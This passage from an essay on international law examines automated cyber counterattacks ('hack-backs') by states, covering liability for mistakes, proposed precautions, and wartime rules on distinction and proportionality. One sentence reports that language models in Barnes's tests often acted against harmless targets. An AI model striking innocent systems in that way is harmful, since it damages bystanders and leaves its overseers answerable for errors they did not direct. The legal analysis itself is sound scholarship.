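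Consent would be simpler. Two governments could agree in advance that each may disable certain kinds of malicious server on the other's territory and must report every case. Software could check that a country is on the list of those that have agreed, then act within seconds without violating its sovereignty. The server's owner and its other customers would still need protection from mistakes.

### Honest mistakes

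Suppose instead that the agency's software disables a server in good faith, and the server turns out to belong to a clinic in a country with no part in the attack. In human rights law and the law of armed conflict, an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts can excuse a state. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake can also excuse a state that takes a countermeasure.

The International Law Commission's commentary on countermeasures makes a state that relies on its own assessment bear the risk of being wrong. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of cyber law edited by Schmitt, reports that most of its experts agreed, because they worried that countermeasures would multiply and lead to escalation. They were more willing to excuse mistakes in self-defence, because hesitating during an armed attack can be disastrous, although a 2003 judgment by the International Court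 of Justice seems to conflict with this. A minority would also excuse reasonable mistakes in countermeasures, arguing that states must be able to defend themselves against lesser attacks too.

Schmitt takes the strict view, except for rules that require intent, such as the ban on intervention. A state owes reparations only for a wrongful act, so if the mistake excused the agency's state, the clinic's country would have to bear the loss. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is to make that state pay for mistakes. His argument is persuasive, and the strict view also gives governments a reason to test their software properly.

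Victims can sometimes get money without a finding that anyone broke the law. The United States compensated the families of those killed by the Vincennes without accepting legal liability. But the settlement came almost eight years later, after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice.

Margulies would make some allowance for careful states. He argues that the duty to act proportionately already implies a duty to take feasible precautions, even in peacetime, though he accepts that this partly describes what the law should become. A state that took the precautions would get the extra leeway he proposes. He describes four:

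- Reconnaissance: studying an adversary's networks before any attack.
- Coordination: having several different models check one another's conclusions.
- Repair: giving outsiders a patch or other help if the response damages their systems.
- Review: having independent experts examine how the software performed.

Coordination and review are sensible, although models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake. Repair would help the clinic, but Margulies concedes that it is the least feasible of the four, partly because states are reluctant to share technical details with rivals.

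Reconnaissance is more troubling. In his example, a state hides software in a rival's government networks to detect attacks and strike back automatically. This could make attribution much more reliable, since the software would detect the attack at its source. But if the rival finds the software, it can't know whether the software is there to defend or to attack first. He considers such spying a duty wherever it is feasible, so rivals that followed his advice could have software capable of attack hidden in one another's networks.

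### Are the existing rules enough?

Schmitt concludes that autonomy presents few challenges for the rules on sovereignty and intervention. Autonomy makes consequences harder to predict, but he considers that a problem of fact, not law. Stroppa is more pessimistic because she thinks current software lacks the awareness and judgement to meet the conditions for countermeasures, necessity or self-defence. These views are compatible, since a rule can be clear and still be impossible to apply properly in two seconds.

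Part of Stroppa's argument is out of date. She writes that programmers cannot encode qualitative assessments and human judgement in software. Language models can now read intelligence reports and compare arguments about proportionality, although the models in Barnes's tests often acted against harmless targets. Stroppa's conclusion still holds for most hack-backs, because better reasoning doesn't give the software evidence it lacks. Accusing another state is also a political act that a government will have to defend to other governments.

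Haataja argues that a planned attack can be easier to keep lawful than an automatic hack-back. The planners know the target and can ask lawyers to assess the likely effects. Stuxnet's designers, for instance, programmed it to act only where it found a particular kind of industrial software. The target of an automatic hack-back, by contrast, depends on the attacker's choices.

### During armed conflict

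In wartime, a defensive purpose does not exempt software from the rules on attacks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". If an army's software destroys an enemy server to stop an intrusion, the same rules apply as if the army had struck first.

Only some cyber operations count as attacks in this sense. The *Tallinn Manual* defines an attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Making a generator destroy itself meets this test, but blocking traffic at a firewall does not. The ICRC also counts disabling a computer without physical damage, though some states disagree. Experts are divided on whether deleting data destroys an "object". An operation can be an attack without being an "armed attack", the more serious event that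 gives a state the right to self-defence.

If an operation is an attack, the principle of distinction requires the attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. A rented server can become a military objective if the enemy uses it for operations and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage, but its civilian customers remain protected. Hospitals have special protection, which they lose only if the enemy uses them for harmful acts. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply. Software that strikes back at a hospital's computers within seconds could hardly meet this requirement.

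The attack must also be proportionate, but the word has a different meaning here from the one it has in peacetime.

| Situation | What the state must compare |
|---|---|
| Countermeasure | The harm it does to the responsible state, and the injury it suffered |
| Self-defence | The force it uses, and what it takes to end the armed attack |
| Attack in armed conflict | The civilian harm it expects, and the military advantage it expects |

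One proportionality setting in the software therefore can't cover all three. Wiping a server that guides enemy missiles might be proportionate in war even if some civilians lost their email. Wiping a server that civilians use would probably be excessive as a countermeasure against the theft of a few documents.

Commanders must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They can take some of these precautions in advance, for example by giving software an expiry date and a narrow target, as Stuxnet had. But when software reacts to an attack that nobody planned for, the commander has not seen the target beforehand, so somebody may have to check it at the time. Even an operation that falls short of an attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Defenders' duties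 include keeping military networks separate from civilian ones as far as they can.

Finally, the protocol requires its parties to review whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire in some or all circumstances. Like testing, this review is harder for software that learns. Margulies adds that the review is easy to pass, since a weapon needs only some lawful use, and that a cyber tool may not count as a weapon.

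The duty to review weapons also does not cover peacetime countermeasures, so a state could build software for automatic hack-backs outside war without having to review it under the protocol. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it reviews its weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber tools from the senior review it requires for autonomous weapons.
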